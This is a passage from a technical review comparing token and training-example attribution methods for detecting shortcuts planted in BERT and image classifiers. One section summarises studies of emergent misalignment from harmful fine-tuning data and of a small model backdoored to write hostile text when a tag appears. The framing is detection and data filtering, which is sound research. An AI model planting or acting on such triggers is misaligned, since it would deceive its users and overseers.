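The mean ranks suggest that gradient times input fails on BERT by often giving the planted token a large negative score when the score should be positive. For the single token on SST-2, it ranked the planted token first in 29% of texts, yet the mean rank was 17, compared with 11 for a random ordering in the LSTM version of the test. In the other 71% of texts, the token's average rank must have been (17 − 0.29)/0.71, or about 23.5. The sentences have about 21 tokens in the LSTM and somewhat more in BERT, which splits rare words and adds markers at both ends, so the planted token must usually have ranked at or near the bottom in those texts.

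The same calculation gives an average rank of about 257 for the failures on IMDB and 55 on Toxicity, also close to the average text lengths of about 239 and 53. The evidence from Toxicity is weaker because its comments vary a lot in length, so the failures could be concentrated in long ones.

A likely reason for the sign errors is LayerNorm, a step that BERT applies to each token's vector before the first layer and repeatedly after that. For a vector x with coordinates xⱼ, its core is

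yⱼ = (xⱼ − mean(x)) / √(ε + Var(x))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling every coordinate of x doubles both the numerator and, almost exactly, the denominator, so y hardly changes. Gradient times input estimates the effect of just such a proportional change, so its total over the coordinates is close to zero. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) derives the exact relation: the total score going into LayerNorm equals the total coming out multiplied by 1 − Var(x)/(ε + Var(x)). With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.001, only about a thousandth of the total remains.

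The vector that enters BERT's first LayerNorm is the sum of three parts, which represent the word, its position and the sentence it belongs to. Multiplying the gradient by each part gives three scores. If these add up to nearly zero, a word score of +3 must come with a combined score of about −3 for position and sentence. Software that uses only the word's part reports one side of this cancellation, while software that uses the whole vector reports the small remainder. There is little reason to trust the sign in either case. The gradient norm doesn't have this problem, which is consistent with its success.

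### Baselines and perturbations

Integrated gradients and LIME both have settings that the user must choose, and Bastings and colleagues found that these made a large difference on BERT. In the results below, integrated gradients explains the model's raw output score, before it is converted into a probability, and LIME replaces words with a token for unknown words. The baseline for integrated gradients is either all zeros, the embedding of the mask token that BERT uses in pre-training, or the embedding of the padding token that fills up short texts.

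| Setting on BERT | SST-2: single | context | order | IMDB: single | context | order | Toxicity: single | context | order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zeros | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, mask | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, padding | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
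| LIME, 100 altered copies | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| LIME, 1,000 altered copies | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had the same precision as gradient times input, to two decimal places, on all nine datasets, whether it averaged over 100 points or 1,000. LayerNorm would explain this too, because shrinking a token's whole vector towards zero barely changes LayerNorm's output until the vector is almost zero. The extra points on the path therefore add almost no information.

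Integrated gradients did better overall with the mask baseline, but explaining the probability instead of the raw score removed much of the gain. For the single-token shortcut on Toxicity, precision fell from 0.69 to 0.27. No version of integrated gradients came close to the gradient norm across all nine datasets.

LIME did better with more altered copies, especially in longer texts, although going from 1,000 to 3,000 added little. Its precision also depended on how it removed words. With 3,000 copies, LIME found the token in context on SST-2 with a precision of 0.88 when it substituted the unknown-word token, but 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 when it deleted words. The team's explanation is that BERT encounters the unknown-word token during fine-tuning but not the mask token. LIME is also slow, since explaining one prediction with 3,000 copies takes 3,000 runs of the model.

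A developer can't tell which attribution settings are best from the highlights on a real model, because the tokens the model relies on are unknown. The developer can instead plant a shortcut in a copy of the training data and choose the settings that recover it, which is reasonable as long as the real shortcut resembles the planted one. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) similarly uses planted actor names to compare attributions against a method based on attention heads.

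The results on BERT may not carry over to generative language models, where two papers from 2026 report weak results for gradient methods. *RIFT* (2026) compared attributions with the effect of replacing single tokens on synthetic tasks. Gradient times input scored 0.18 to 0.33, while two variants of the paper's own method scored 0.51 to 0.62. The models had at most 4 billion parameters. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) found that integrated gradients often got low or negative scores on a version of the sufficiency test. Both papers propose a competing method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

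### A possible flaw in the 2020 comparison

Han and colleagues used gradient times input on BERT, the combination that did badly on all nine planted datasets. If gradient times input often gives the decisive word a large score with the wrong sign, the word with the most negative score may be the one that mattered most. That would explain why, in NLI, deleting that word changed the list of influential examples the most. The influence functions could then be right, and their conflict with the attribution scores would have little to do with NLI.

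The sentiment results are evidence against this explanation, because the same attribution on the same type of model gave the expected order in both sentiment tests. If the signs were random, the most positive and most negative words would have had similar effects on average in sentiment analysis as well as in NLI. A weak attribution could explain the contrast if its signs are less reliable for sentence pairs, or for the template sentences of HANS, but Bastings and colleagues did not test NLI.

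Chance could have contributed too, because the results come from so few test inputs. The models also differed from those in the planted tests. Han and colleagues attributed predictions to ordinary words whose embeddings were frozen, while the planted tokens were new to BERT, which learned their embeddings during fine-tuning.

So a poor attribution method may explain part of the disagreement in NLI, but probably not all of it, given the sentiment results. LIME would be a better choice for repeating the comparison, since its scores have signs and it did much better on BERT. The gradient norm wouldn't work, because its scores have no sign and so can't identify a most negative word. The simplest check would be to record whether deleting the most negative word raises the model's confidence, as its negative score implies.

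### The dispute over a score of 12%

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran their own planted-word test in an early version of their study. In 30% of the SST training examples, they added the word "dragon" if the review was positive and "lizard" if it was negative. They then checked how often each attribution method ranked the planted word first. The gradient did so in 12.1% of cases, integrated gradients in 13.5%, and the best of the study's proposed hybrid methods in 99.0%.

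Bastings and colleagues blame the low figures on a poor configuration. Pezeshkpour and colleagues reduced each gradient vector to a single score by averaging its coordinates instead of taking its length, citing earlier work in which this had been effective. Positive and negative coordinates can cancel in an average. For example, a gradient of (3, −3, 1, −1) has an average of 0 and a length of about 4.5.

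On BERT, the cancellation should be complete. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each token's vector, so adding the same amount to every coordinate leaves its output unchanged. The coordinates of the gradient must therefore add up to exactly zero for every word. If the software takes the gradient at the embeddings, before the first LayerNorm, the averages it ranks are only rounding errors. These errors will tend to be larger for tokens with larger gradients, but their signs will be roughly random. A dominant planted token should then come first in about half the texts and last in the rest.

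The figures Bastings and colleagues report for averaging on BERT fit this well. Precision was between 0.34 and 0.46 on all nine datasets, and the single token's mean rank on SST-2 was 12 or 13, about halfway down the ranking of the sentence's tokens.

This supports their criticism but doesn't explain the whole shortfall. With the same averaging, they still found the single token on SST-2 in 41% of cases, more than three times as often as in the "dragon" and "lizard" test. Another difference between the two tests may explain the rest. "Dragon" and "lizard" always agreed with the review's true sentiment, so a model could often ignore them and still be right. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not report checking whether the model relied on these words. If it relied on "charming" instead, an attribution that ranked "charming" above "dragon" was correct, but the test counted it as a failure.

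Putting "lizard" into positive reviews would show how often the planted word overrides the rest of the text. Restricting the test to those reviews and using the gradient norm would give a fairer baseline for judging hybrid methods.

### Both tokens highlighted, but no order

Token highlights also can't show that the order of the two planted tokens determines the label, whatever settings the attribution method uses. In "A slow #0 and tedious #1 film", the correct highlights are on "#0" and "#1". Swapping these two tokens changes the label from negative to positive, but the correct highlights are still on the same two tokens. The gradient norm's precision@2 of 1.00 on SST-2 therefore shows only that it ranked both planted tokens at the top.

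The scores can be identical as well. Suppose the model's output for the label it predicts is x·y, as in the earlier toy rule, where x and y are now the two planted tokens. Their order determines whether the model predicts "negative" or "positive", but the output is x·y either way, so integrated gradients gives each token 0.5 in both orders. A model with the token-in-context shortcut, where order doesn't matter, could have the same output and scores. The highlights correctly identify the two tokens in all these cases, but a reader can't tell from them which rule the model follows.

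Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that token attribution scores do not show a model's logic or how words interact. They left out abstract shortcuts such as lexical overlap partly because they doubted that a person could spot even a simple rule about position from a dozen highlighted texts. Sarpong and Commey likewise say that the main difficulty for attribution in NLP is that it neglects how words combine.

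A developer could still recover the planted rule by comparing several predictions. If "#0" and "#1" are the top tokens for both labels, their presence alone can't determine the label, so the developer might suspect word order and test it by swapping the tokens. This works because the same two tokens recur in every example. But a model that confuses who paid whom does so with "judge" and "actor" in one sentence and "doctor" and "lawyer" in another, so no pair of words would stand out across the highlights.

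### Token attributions during fine-tuning

All the results so far come from explaining finished models. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) instead tracks how attributions change during training, hoping to detect when a model starts to depend on a shortcut. He fine-tuned DistilBERT and MiniLM, two small relatives of BERT, on SST-2 and QNLI for five epochs (passes through the training data). After each epoch, he calculated gradient times input for the same 500 validation examples. He took the absolute value of each score, which avoids the problem with signs, and scaled the scores in each text to sum to 1.

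He defines explanation drift, Dₜ, as the average change in the ranking of tokens since the previous epoch:

Dₜ = average over texts of (1 − rank correlation between the scores at epochs t and t − 1)

The "reasoning stabilization point" is the first epoch t at which the average of Dₜ and Dₜ₊₁ is no higher than the median drift of the whole run. It fell at epoch 3 in all 24 runs, which covered two models, two datasets, three random seeds, and training with and without a planted shortcut. Dhayalkar concludes that the evidence behind a model's predictions stabilises early, while accuracy changes little afterwards.

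However, the definition alone produces this result whenever drift falls steadily. Five epochs give four drift values, for example 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 for epochs 2 to 5. Their median is 0.15, the average of the middle two. The average of the current and next values is 0.30 at epoch 2, which is above the median, and 0.15 at epoch 3, which meets the condition. Any steadily falling values would give epoch 3, however large they were, because the average at that epoch uses the same two values as the median. The agreement across 24 runs is therefore weak evidence that attributions settle at a particular time.

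Dhayalkar planted a shortcut by putting a special token for the label at the start of each training example with a probability of 80%. The validation data contained no such tokens. He then measured the token's share of the total attribution in 200 training examples that had it. In the plotted runs, one for each setting, the share peaked near epoch 3 while validation accuracy stayed high. He takes this as a sign that attributions can reveal a growing reliance on a shortcut even when accuracy does not.

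The stabilisation point was the same with and without the shortcut, so it didn't detect the shortcut. The token's share of the attribution is more informative, but calculating it requires knowing which token to watch. Peak validation accuracy was 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points lower in all four settings than in the runs without planted tokens. Such a drop could help reveal a shortcut, but a developer dealing with a real one would usually have no clean run for comparison.

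Dhayalkar does not report a test in which the planted token contradicts the label. Running such a test after each epoch would show when the model's predictions begin to follow the token and whether the token's share of the attribution rises at the same time.

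## Highlighting words inside influential training examples

When Dhayalkar tracked how much attribution a planted token received, he had to measure it in training examples because his validation texts did not contain the token. Token attributions can only highlight words that are in the input, but a model can also make a mistake because a cue is missing.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the corner of training images of sheep and fine-tuned a classifier to tell sheep from cows. The classifier learned to rely on the square, so it often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM, a standard highlighting method for images, mainly marked the sheep in a misclassified test image. The most influential training images for that prediction showed sheep with the red square, and highlighting the pixels inside them revealed the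 square.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues introduced training-feature attribution (TFA) for text. TFA uses instance attribution to retrieve influential training examples, then token attribution to score the words inside them.

### Scoring a training word by its effect on influence

One way to score the words is to take the gradient of the influence itself. If the test example and the model's parameters stay fixed, the influence of a training example z depends only on its label and its embeddings x₁ to xₙ:

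I(x₁, ..., xₙ) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient of I with respect to xⱼ shows how a small change to word j would change the example's influence on this prediction. The length of that gradient, or its product with the embedding, gives one number per word. The same approach works for any differentiable retrieval score, such as the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts.

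The highlights therefore depend on the test input. Bacha and George found that, in a training photograph showing both a person and a dog, the person was highlighted when the test image was labelled "person" and the dog when it was labelled "dog".

They also work through a linear model that has to learn y = x₁ + x₂. Every training point except (0, c) has x₂ = 0, so the model can learn about x₂ only from that point. They fit the model with ridge regression, which penalises large weights with strength λ. At a test point (0, t), the prediction is tc²/(c² + λ), or 0.8 if c = 2, t = 1 and λ = 1. Instance attribution assigns the whole 0.8 to the point (0, 2), and TFA assigns it to that point's second coordinate. This is correct, but the point's first coordinate is zero, so finding the point already identifies the feature.

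The result is less reassuring when a training example has several features. Suppose a sentiment classifier adds up learned word weights and converts the sum into a probability. "Charming" has a weight of 2, while "film" and "long" have weights of 0. A positive test review contains "charming" and "film", and a positive training review contains all three words. The classifier gives both reviews an 88% probability of being positive, entirely because of "charming".

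For a positive review with word counts x, the loss gradient is −(1 − p)x. The table lists scores for the words in the training review, computed from two simple retrieval scores: the dot product and the cosine of the two loss gradients.

| Word in the training review | In the test review? | Learned weight | TFA score, dot product | TFA score, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | yes | 2 | −0.036 | 0.136 |
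| film | yes | 0 | 0.014 | 0.136 |
| long | no | 0 | 0 | −0.272 |

With the dot product, "film" gets the highest score although it doesn't affect the classifier's prediction. "Charming" gets a negative score because more of it would make the classifier more confident about the training review, which would shrink that review's loss gradient and so its influence. Ranking by absolute value would put "charming" first. With the cosine, the confidence cancels out, so the scores don't depend on the learned weights.

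BERT should be a less extreme case because fine-tuning shapes its internal representations, so a word that the model ignores should change them less. Still, a high TFA score means only that a word makes the training example more influential, and we need other evidence to show that the model uses that word.

Bacha and George tested their highlights by measuring what a model learns from them. They took 50 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and the 20 most supportive held-out images for each. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels in each supportive image, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained the model on the result for one more step. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083.

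The highlighted pixels outperformed random ones when between 10% and 60% of the image was kept. However, the complete images lowered the loss by 0.218, and the top 20% of pixels accounted for only about a third of that reduction. The margins of error are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 1,000 image pairs were independent, although each test image occurs in 20 of them.

### From highlighted words to a suspected artefact

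Pezeshkpour and colleagues describe three ways to summarise the results for text. Heatmaps show the influential training examples with their words highlighted. Token counts list the words that most often receive high scores across those examples. The third option is to train a simple classifier to separate the most influential examples from the least influential by their words, then look at the words with the largest weights.

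Token counts and the classifier suit granular artefacts, because the same token recurs. For lexical overlap, a list of frequent words would include "judge", "actor" and "doctor" but wouldn't show that each occurs in both sentences of a pair. A heatmap shows the whole sentences, so a reader might notice the repetition.

The discovery procedure has four steps:

1. Assemble a validation set.
2. Compute attributions for the model's predictions on it.
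3. Look for features that recur in the highlights and the influential examples.
4. Change a suspected feature in the validation inputs and check whether the predictions change.

The first three steps produce candidates for a claim of reliance, and the last step supports the claim. The procedure also depends heavily on the first step. Pezeshkpour and colleagues caution that the validation set must already contain the artefact, and they claim only that TFA can uncover artefacts efficiently when a challenging validation set is available. HANS is such a set, but McCoy and colleagues built it because they already suspected the overlap rule. An ordinary held-out set may contain no errors that prompt a closer look.

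### Film ratings, tweets and yes/no questions

Some IMDB film reviews include a rating such as "8/10". Integrated gradients placed the rating among the top five tokens in 78% of the reviews tested, and the best hybrid did so in 99%. Instance attribution alone scored 0% because it ranks whole reviews instead of words, so its score doesn't show whether the influential reviews contained ratings.

The hybrid's lead has little practical value here. If integrated gradients reveals the rating in 78% of reviews, a developer who reads three reviews has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once, assuming the misses are independent. Better settings might also raise the 78%, given the dispute over the planted words. The hybrid's 99% is the score of the best of several hybrids, which a developer could not have identified without knowing that ratings were the artefact.

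A rating also reflects what the reviewer thought, so whether it counts as an artefact depends on the task. It is an artefact if the model is supposed to judge sentiment from the prose, for instance because it will later process texts without ratings.

In the second dataset, of tweets, the suspected artefact was the word "white". Masking it flipped 33.3% of the model's predictions, compared with 1.8% for masking a random token. This is good evidence that the model relies on the word, but weaker evidence that it is using a shortcut. A random token is often "the" or a comma, so masking almost any meaningful word would probably have more effect. Masking "white" can also change which group a tweet is about, which may change the correct label. A better test would use other words for groups of people as the control and check by hand whether the correct label changes.

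BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, avoids this ambiguity. Some of its questions ask whether two things are the same. Rewording such a question as "Is X different from Y?" should always reverse the answer, but the model's answer changed in only 23% of cases.

In the other 77%, the model gave the same answer to opposite questions, so it was right about exactly one of them. Even if it answered both versions correctly in all the remaining cases, its accuracy across the two versions would be 61.5%. The model clearly does not handle the comparison properly. Its answers could instead depend on the subject of the passage, the words that the passage and question share, or a general tendency to say "yes", but the result doesn't identify which.

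### Why similarity finds more overlap than influence

On HANS, the choice of retrieval method made the largest difference. Hybrids that retrieved training examples by similarity highlighted overlapping words in 71.6% to 80.9% of cases, compared with 37.9% to 39.5% for hybrids that used influence. The lower figures are close to what highlighting hypothesis words at random might produce, since about 40% of the hypothesis's words in a random sample of MNLI pairs also occur in the premise.

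Results in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* complicate the conclusion that similarity is better at exposing the shortcut. The study fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs and retrieved training examples for HANS pairs that the model wrongly classified as entailments. The second column of the table gives the average overlap rate of the ten highest-ranked examples. In a separate test on 50 ordinary inputs, the study removed the 50 or 500 highest-ranked training examples, retrained the model, and measured how far the probability of its original prediction fell. The last two columns give those drops in percentage points.

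| Retrieval method | Overlap rate, top ten | Drop, 50 removed | Drop, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.40 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Separate text-embedding model, cosine | 0.39 | not reported | not reported |
| BERT's representation, Euclidean distance | 0.57 | 10.2 | 26.6 |
| BERT's representation, cosine | 0.56 | 8.8 | 30.6 |
| BERT's representation, dot product | 0.44 | 10.6 | 27.3 |
| Influence function | 0.44 | 4.2 | 40.7 |
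| Influence function, normalised | 0.56 | 6.8 | 34.7 |
| Loss gradients, dot product | 0.44 | 2.2 | 44.6 |
| Loss gradients, cosine | 0.56 | 3.0 | 27.9 |

Normalisation mattered more than the choice between similarity and influence. The normalised influence function retrieved as much overlap as the best similarity methods, while the dot product of representations retrieved as little as the plain influence function. Without normalisation, the same few high-loss training examples tended to top the influence rankings for many test inputs.

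The methods with the highest overlap rates also didn't have the largest effect on retraining. Removing the 500 most influential examples lowered the model's confidence by 40.7 points, more than removing the 500 most similar ones did. When only 50 were removed, the similar examples had the larger effect. The retraining test used ordinary inputs rather than HANS pairs, so its results aren't directly comparable with the overlap rates. Still, the overlap rate can't substitute for measuring the effect of retraining.

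Similarity search may retrieve training pairs with high overlap even if the model doesn't rely on overlap. The representation comes from the last layer before classification, where inputs with the same predicted label tend to lie close together. A HANS pair misclassified as entailment will therefore have other predicted entailments as its neighbours. Entailments in MNLI may have more overlap than other pairs, which would raise the overlap rate among these neighbours. Random training pairs that the model classifies as entailment would be a fairer baseline than random pairs from the whole training set.

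The separate embedding model did no better than random selection. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that resemblance between the texts is enough to produce overlapping pairs. Something BERT learned during fine-tuning does produce them, but we can't tell whether it is overlap or just the label. The study also notes that similarity is not guaranteed to reflect influence at all.

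A direct check would repeat the similarity search on a second model that does not follow the overlap rule, such as BERT after training on MNLI with the HANS-like pairs that McCoy and colleagues added. If the search retrieved just as many overlapping pairs for that model, retrieving them would not be evidence that a model relies on overlap.

### Form and content in gradients

Normalised gradients can also match training examples by form when a user expects them to match by content. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated form from content by rewriting the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and JSON. Any two of the resulting 35 datasets could share a benchmark, a format or neither.

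They measured the average cosine between the loss gradients of examples from two datasets. Gradients are noisy to different degrees, so they corrected each average by the agreement within the two datasets:

corrected alignment = average cosine between A and B / √(average cosine within A × average cosine within B)

For example, if the average is 0.08 between two datasets and 0.2 within each of them, the corrected alignment is 0.4. Pairs from different benchmarks with the same answer format scored near 0.4, and pairs from the same benchmark with different answer formats scored near 0. The pattern held for eight models from four families and at every stage of training examined.

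Kim and colleagues also examined the training examples chosen for three target benchmarks by LESS, which selects fine-tuning data by gradient similarity. For a multiple-choice benchmark, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common among the chosen examples as in the whole pool.

A gradient ranking that responds to form could help find shortcuts, since many shortcuts are patterns of form. Such a ranking also raises the risk of false alarms, as with the overlap curve that Han and colleagues fitted. In the experiment, the loss covered only the answer, so some effect of the answer's format was to be expected. The findings carry over only partly to a classifier such as BERT on MNLI, whose examples all have the same answer format.

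Schoenegger and Roth found something similar when they read 60 comparisons of the training examples that different methods ranked closest to a given example. Methods that used gradients or text embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff. These differ in topic, but in both the model does something other than solve a task. Search by shared words often returned examples with the same instruction template. Readers who each saw only one of these lists could form very different ideas of what mattered. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone could pick the attribution method that supports the claim they want to make. Hybrids increase this risk because they add choices of token attribution and summary.

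### Token scores in generative models

Influence functions for generative models usually use the average loss over all the tokens in a document. If only five of 500 tokens are relevant, those five get 1% of the weight. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) instead scores each token separately and combines only the highest scores into a document score, which improved attribution. The token scores then help select the training examples as well as explain them.

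*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids differentiating the influence with respect to the training text. It starts from a generated text and produces two updated versions of the model. A token in a training document gets a high score if the two versions assign it very different log-probabilities:

score(token t) = |log p₊(token t | earlier tokens) − log p₋(token t | earlier tokens)|

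In one example, the method highlighted the phrase "centered on the city of Rome". In another, about style, it emphasised first-person narration. These examples make the method look promising but don't test it, because a highlight can be plausible without being faithful. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so a reader can't tell whether a token supports the generated text or counts against it.

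### Influence on a concept instead of a prediction

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses training examples to explain a direction v in a model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer. A direction can represent a trait such as flattery. Researchers can obtain one by training a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations, or from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that are often easier to interpret. An ordinary influence function starts from one output instead, and that output's wording and topic can dominate the ranking of training examples.

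For an input x, the strength of the concept is the dot product of v with the activations a(x) at a chosen layer:

f_v(x) = v · a(x)

Replacing the test loss in the influence formula with f_v gives the estimated effect of more weight on training example z:

effect(z) = −∇f_v(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Kowal and colleagues write the formula without the minus sign, which only reverses the sign convention. The calculation still needs a test input, but it now measures how training changes one property of the model's processing of that input.

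Concept Influence has two faster approximations, which ignore the curvature and how a parameter update carries over from one input to another. Projection difference measures how much more strongly the training response expresses the concept than the model's own response does. Vector filter drops the comparison and calculates v · a(z) for the training example. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, about the same as ordinary influence functions, while projection difference took 142 and vector filter 57. The times for Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions don't include preparing the inverse Hessian.

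The main tests concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets in which half the responses were bad: extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and incorrect maths solutions. They ranked the training examples by their estimated effect on an "evil" trait, removed the highest or lowest ranked, and retrained the model. Another language model then rated its answers from 0 to 100.

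On Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence separated the harmful examples best in all four datasets. Training on the top 10% to 20% of examples could make the model more "evil" than training on all of them. On the insecure code dataset, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on a selected subset. For the other trait, sycophancy, projection difference did better than Concept Influence on the opinions and medical advice datasets.

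Vector filter sometimes failed completely on the incorrect maths solutions. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so its activations may not point in the "evil" direction even if training on it increases the trait. Like similarity search, vector filter finds examples that express a concept, which may not be the examples the model learned it from.

The fast method, vector filter, did best on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. Training on all the English data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that vector filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on the smallest subsets, though the difference was within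 the margin of error, and did better on subsets larger than 10% of the data.

Kowal and colleagues also group training examples by sparse autoencoder features, so a reader sees labelled themes instead of a list of texts. For a fine-tuned model's violent answer to a question about revenge, the features ranked highly by ordinary influence functions included legal terms, tax relief and food, while those ranked highly by Concept Influence included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The top feature scored nearly 2,000 times as high with Concept Influence, a ratio that means little because ordinary influence functions estimate a change in loss and Concept Influence estimates a change in activation. Removing the examples with the top-ranked features is a better test, and this reduced the trait more when the features were ranked by Concept Influence.

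None of these experiments involves a shortcut such as word overlap. To apply the method to overlap, a developer would first need to train a probe to separate pairs with high and low overlap, ideally with balanced labels so that the probe doesn't just learn entailment. This requires the developer to suspect overlap already. A probe can also find a property in the activations that the model never uses for its prediction.

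The method's aim can also conflict with the search for shortcuts. Kowal and colleagues treat surface matches as a flaw in influence functions. They cite Han and colleagues as having found that influential examples share many words with the test input, but Han and colleagues described overlap between the premise and hypothesis within each influential example, even when the example shared no content words with the test pair. Someone looking for shortcuts wants to find that surface pattern, and a method that steers towards meaningful concepts could hide it.

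A smaller experiment by Kowal and colleagues comes closer to a planted shortcut. They trained a 33-million-parameter model to write stories normally but produce hostile text whenever the prompt contained a certain tag. They compared the internal features of models trained with and without the hostile examples, and selected those that appeared only after the hostile training. Using these features as concepts, Concept Influence ranked the training examples with the tag far above the clean ones, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. The procedure needed no description of the tag or the hostile behaviour, but it required separate sets of clean and hostile data and the model from before the hostile training. A developer who suspects an unknown artefact in a crowdsourced dataset doesn't have the data divided this way.

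## Finding a shortcut that nobody has named in advance

Han and colleagues could fit their overlap curve only because they already suspected overlap. A developer with a new dataset may not suspect any particular shortcut. Pezeshkpour and colleagues were in this position with their tweets and yes/no questions, and reading influential examples helped them in only one of the two cases.

For the tweets, they compared the influential training examples behind correct and incorrect predictions. The two groups seemed to differ, but the team found nothing unusual in them. Lists of frequently highlighted tokens were more useful. Integrated gradients highlighted "you", "@", "the" and several punctuation marks, and the hybrid added "white", "trash", "is" and "!". Masking any one of these tokens except "white" changed 5.0% to 13.6% of predictions. A simple count-based measure of how strongly each word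 is associated with a label also ranked "trash", "is", "the" and the full stop highly.

For the yes/no questions, reading the examples revealed a suspicious pattern across tokens that nobody had named in advance. The team noticed that the most influential training questions often had the same form as the misclassified one, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Rewording a question as "Is X and Y the same?" should never change the answer, but it changed 10% of the model's predictions. The pattern isn't an artefact by the team's own definition, because the form is not associated with either answer in the training data.

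### Nine participants and planted words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then tested whether other people could find artefacts this way. They planted words in IMDB film reviews so that the words almost determined the label in the training data but not in the test data. There were three versions:

- They inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as "bizarre" or "cinematic", into positive reviews.
- They replaced the names in positive reviews with one of six common first names, such as "Jacob" or "Emma".
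- They kept male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones, and replaced the others with forms of "they".

The participants were nine graduate students in NLP and machine learning. Each did three tasks, with a different type of artefact and explanation method each time. In each task, they saw ten misclassified reviews with explanations and had to name the most probable artefacts and the label that went with each. They could also type in their own texts to see what the model predicted.

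| Explanation | Artefacts identified | Correct label for them | Model queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Token attributions | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Hybrid | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The participants found almost none of the planted words with influential examples. If 3.7% is the average of nine individual scores, it could mean that one person found two of the six words and the other eight found none. The perfect score for labels would then be based on about two words.

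Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that people mostly gave up early on this task because they had to work out for themselves why a long review was influential. Participants spent nearly as long on influential examples as on token attributions but queried the model less than a third as often, so they probably had few ideas to test. A planted adjective is only one of about 240 tokens in an IMDB review. The adjectives were also interchangeable, so a review with "bizarre" and one with "cinematic" could both be influential without sharing a planted word.

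The hybrid's lead over token attributions is much less certain. A gap of 15.4 percentage points among nine people is equivalent to 1.4 people finding every word instead of none, and the study gives no margins of error. The team paired methods with artefact types at random, so one method may have been paired with the easier artefacts more often. The token attributions came from integrated gradients, which did much worse than the gradient norm on BERT in the planted-word tests by Bastings and colleagues, so a better attribution method might have closed the gap. The study also had no task without explanations, so we don't know how many artefacts people would have found just by reading the reviews and querying the model.

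The queries were important to the experiment. *ExSum* (2022) points out that people who say a model relies on a watermark mean that it would probably do so in any image with that watermark, not just in the ones they saw. Ten reviews are weak evidence for such a general claim, and trying a suspected word in new texts is a good way to check it.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also gave the participants a large hint. They told them that the artefacts were correlations between the label and the presence or absence of specific words, but not which words. Someone with the same hint would probably never consider lexical overlap.

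The methods could also rank differently for abstract patterns. Sentence pairs in NLI are short, so reading ten influential pairs takes little effort, and a pair that consists of "Because you're having fun" twice is hard to miss. A harder experiment could use the planted shortcuts in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), which include sets of synonyms and categories such as countries and cities. Participants would then have to notice that different words belong together.

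### Radiographs with a hospital tag

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user gets no hint about the shortcut. They imagine an engineer checking a model that detects arthritis in knee radiographs. The model relies on a tag that a hospital adds to its images, but the engineer has no reason to suspect this.

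All their experiments used images: hand radiographs sorted by age group, knee radiographs graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class, for example in all hand radiographs of children before puberty.

To check that a model relied on the cue, they took images without it that the model did not already assign to the planted class j, and added it:

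spurious score = P(prediction with the cue = j, given that the prediction without it ≠ j)

They called a model "spurious" if the score was above 0.85 and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. They then compared the two models' explanations using three measures:

- The known-cue measure compares the spurious model's explanation of an image that contains the cue with an ideal explanation that marks only the cue. High similarity means that the method finds a cue the user already suspects.
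- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two models' explanations of images without the cue. High similarity means that nothing in the explanation would alert a user who has only such images.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' explanations of images with the cue. High similarity means that the normal model also appears to rely on it.

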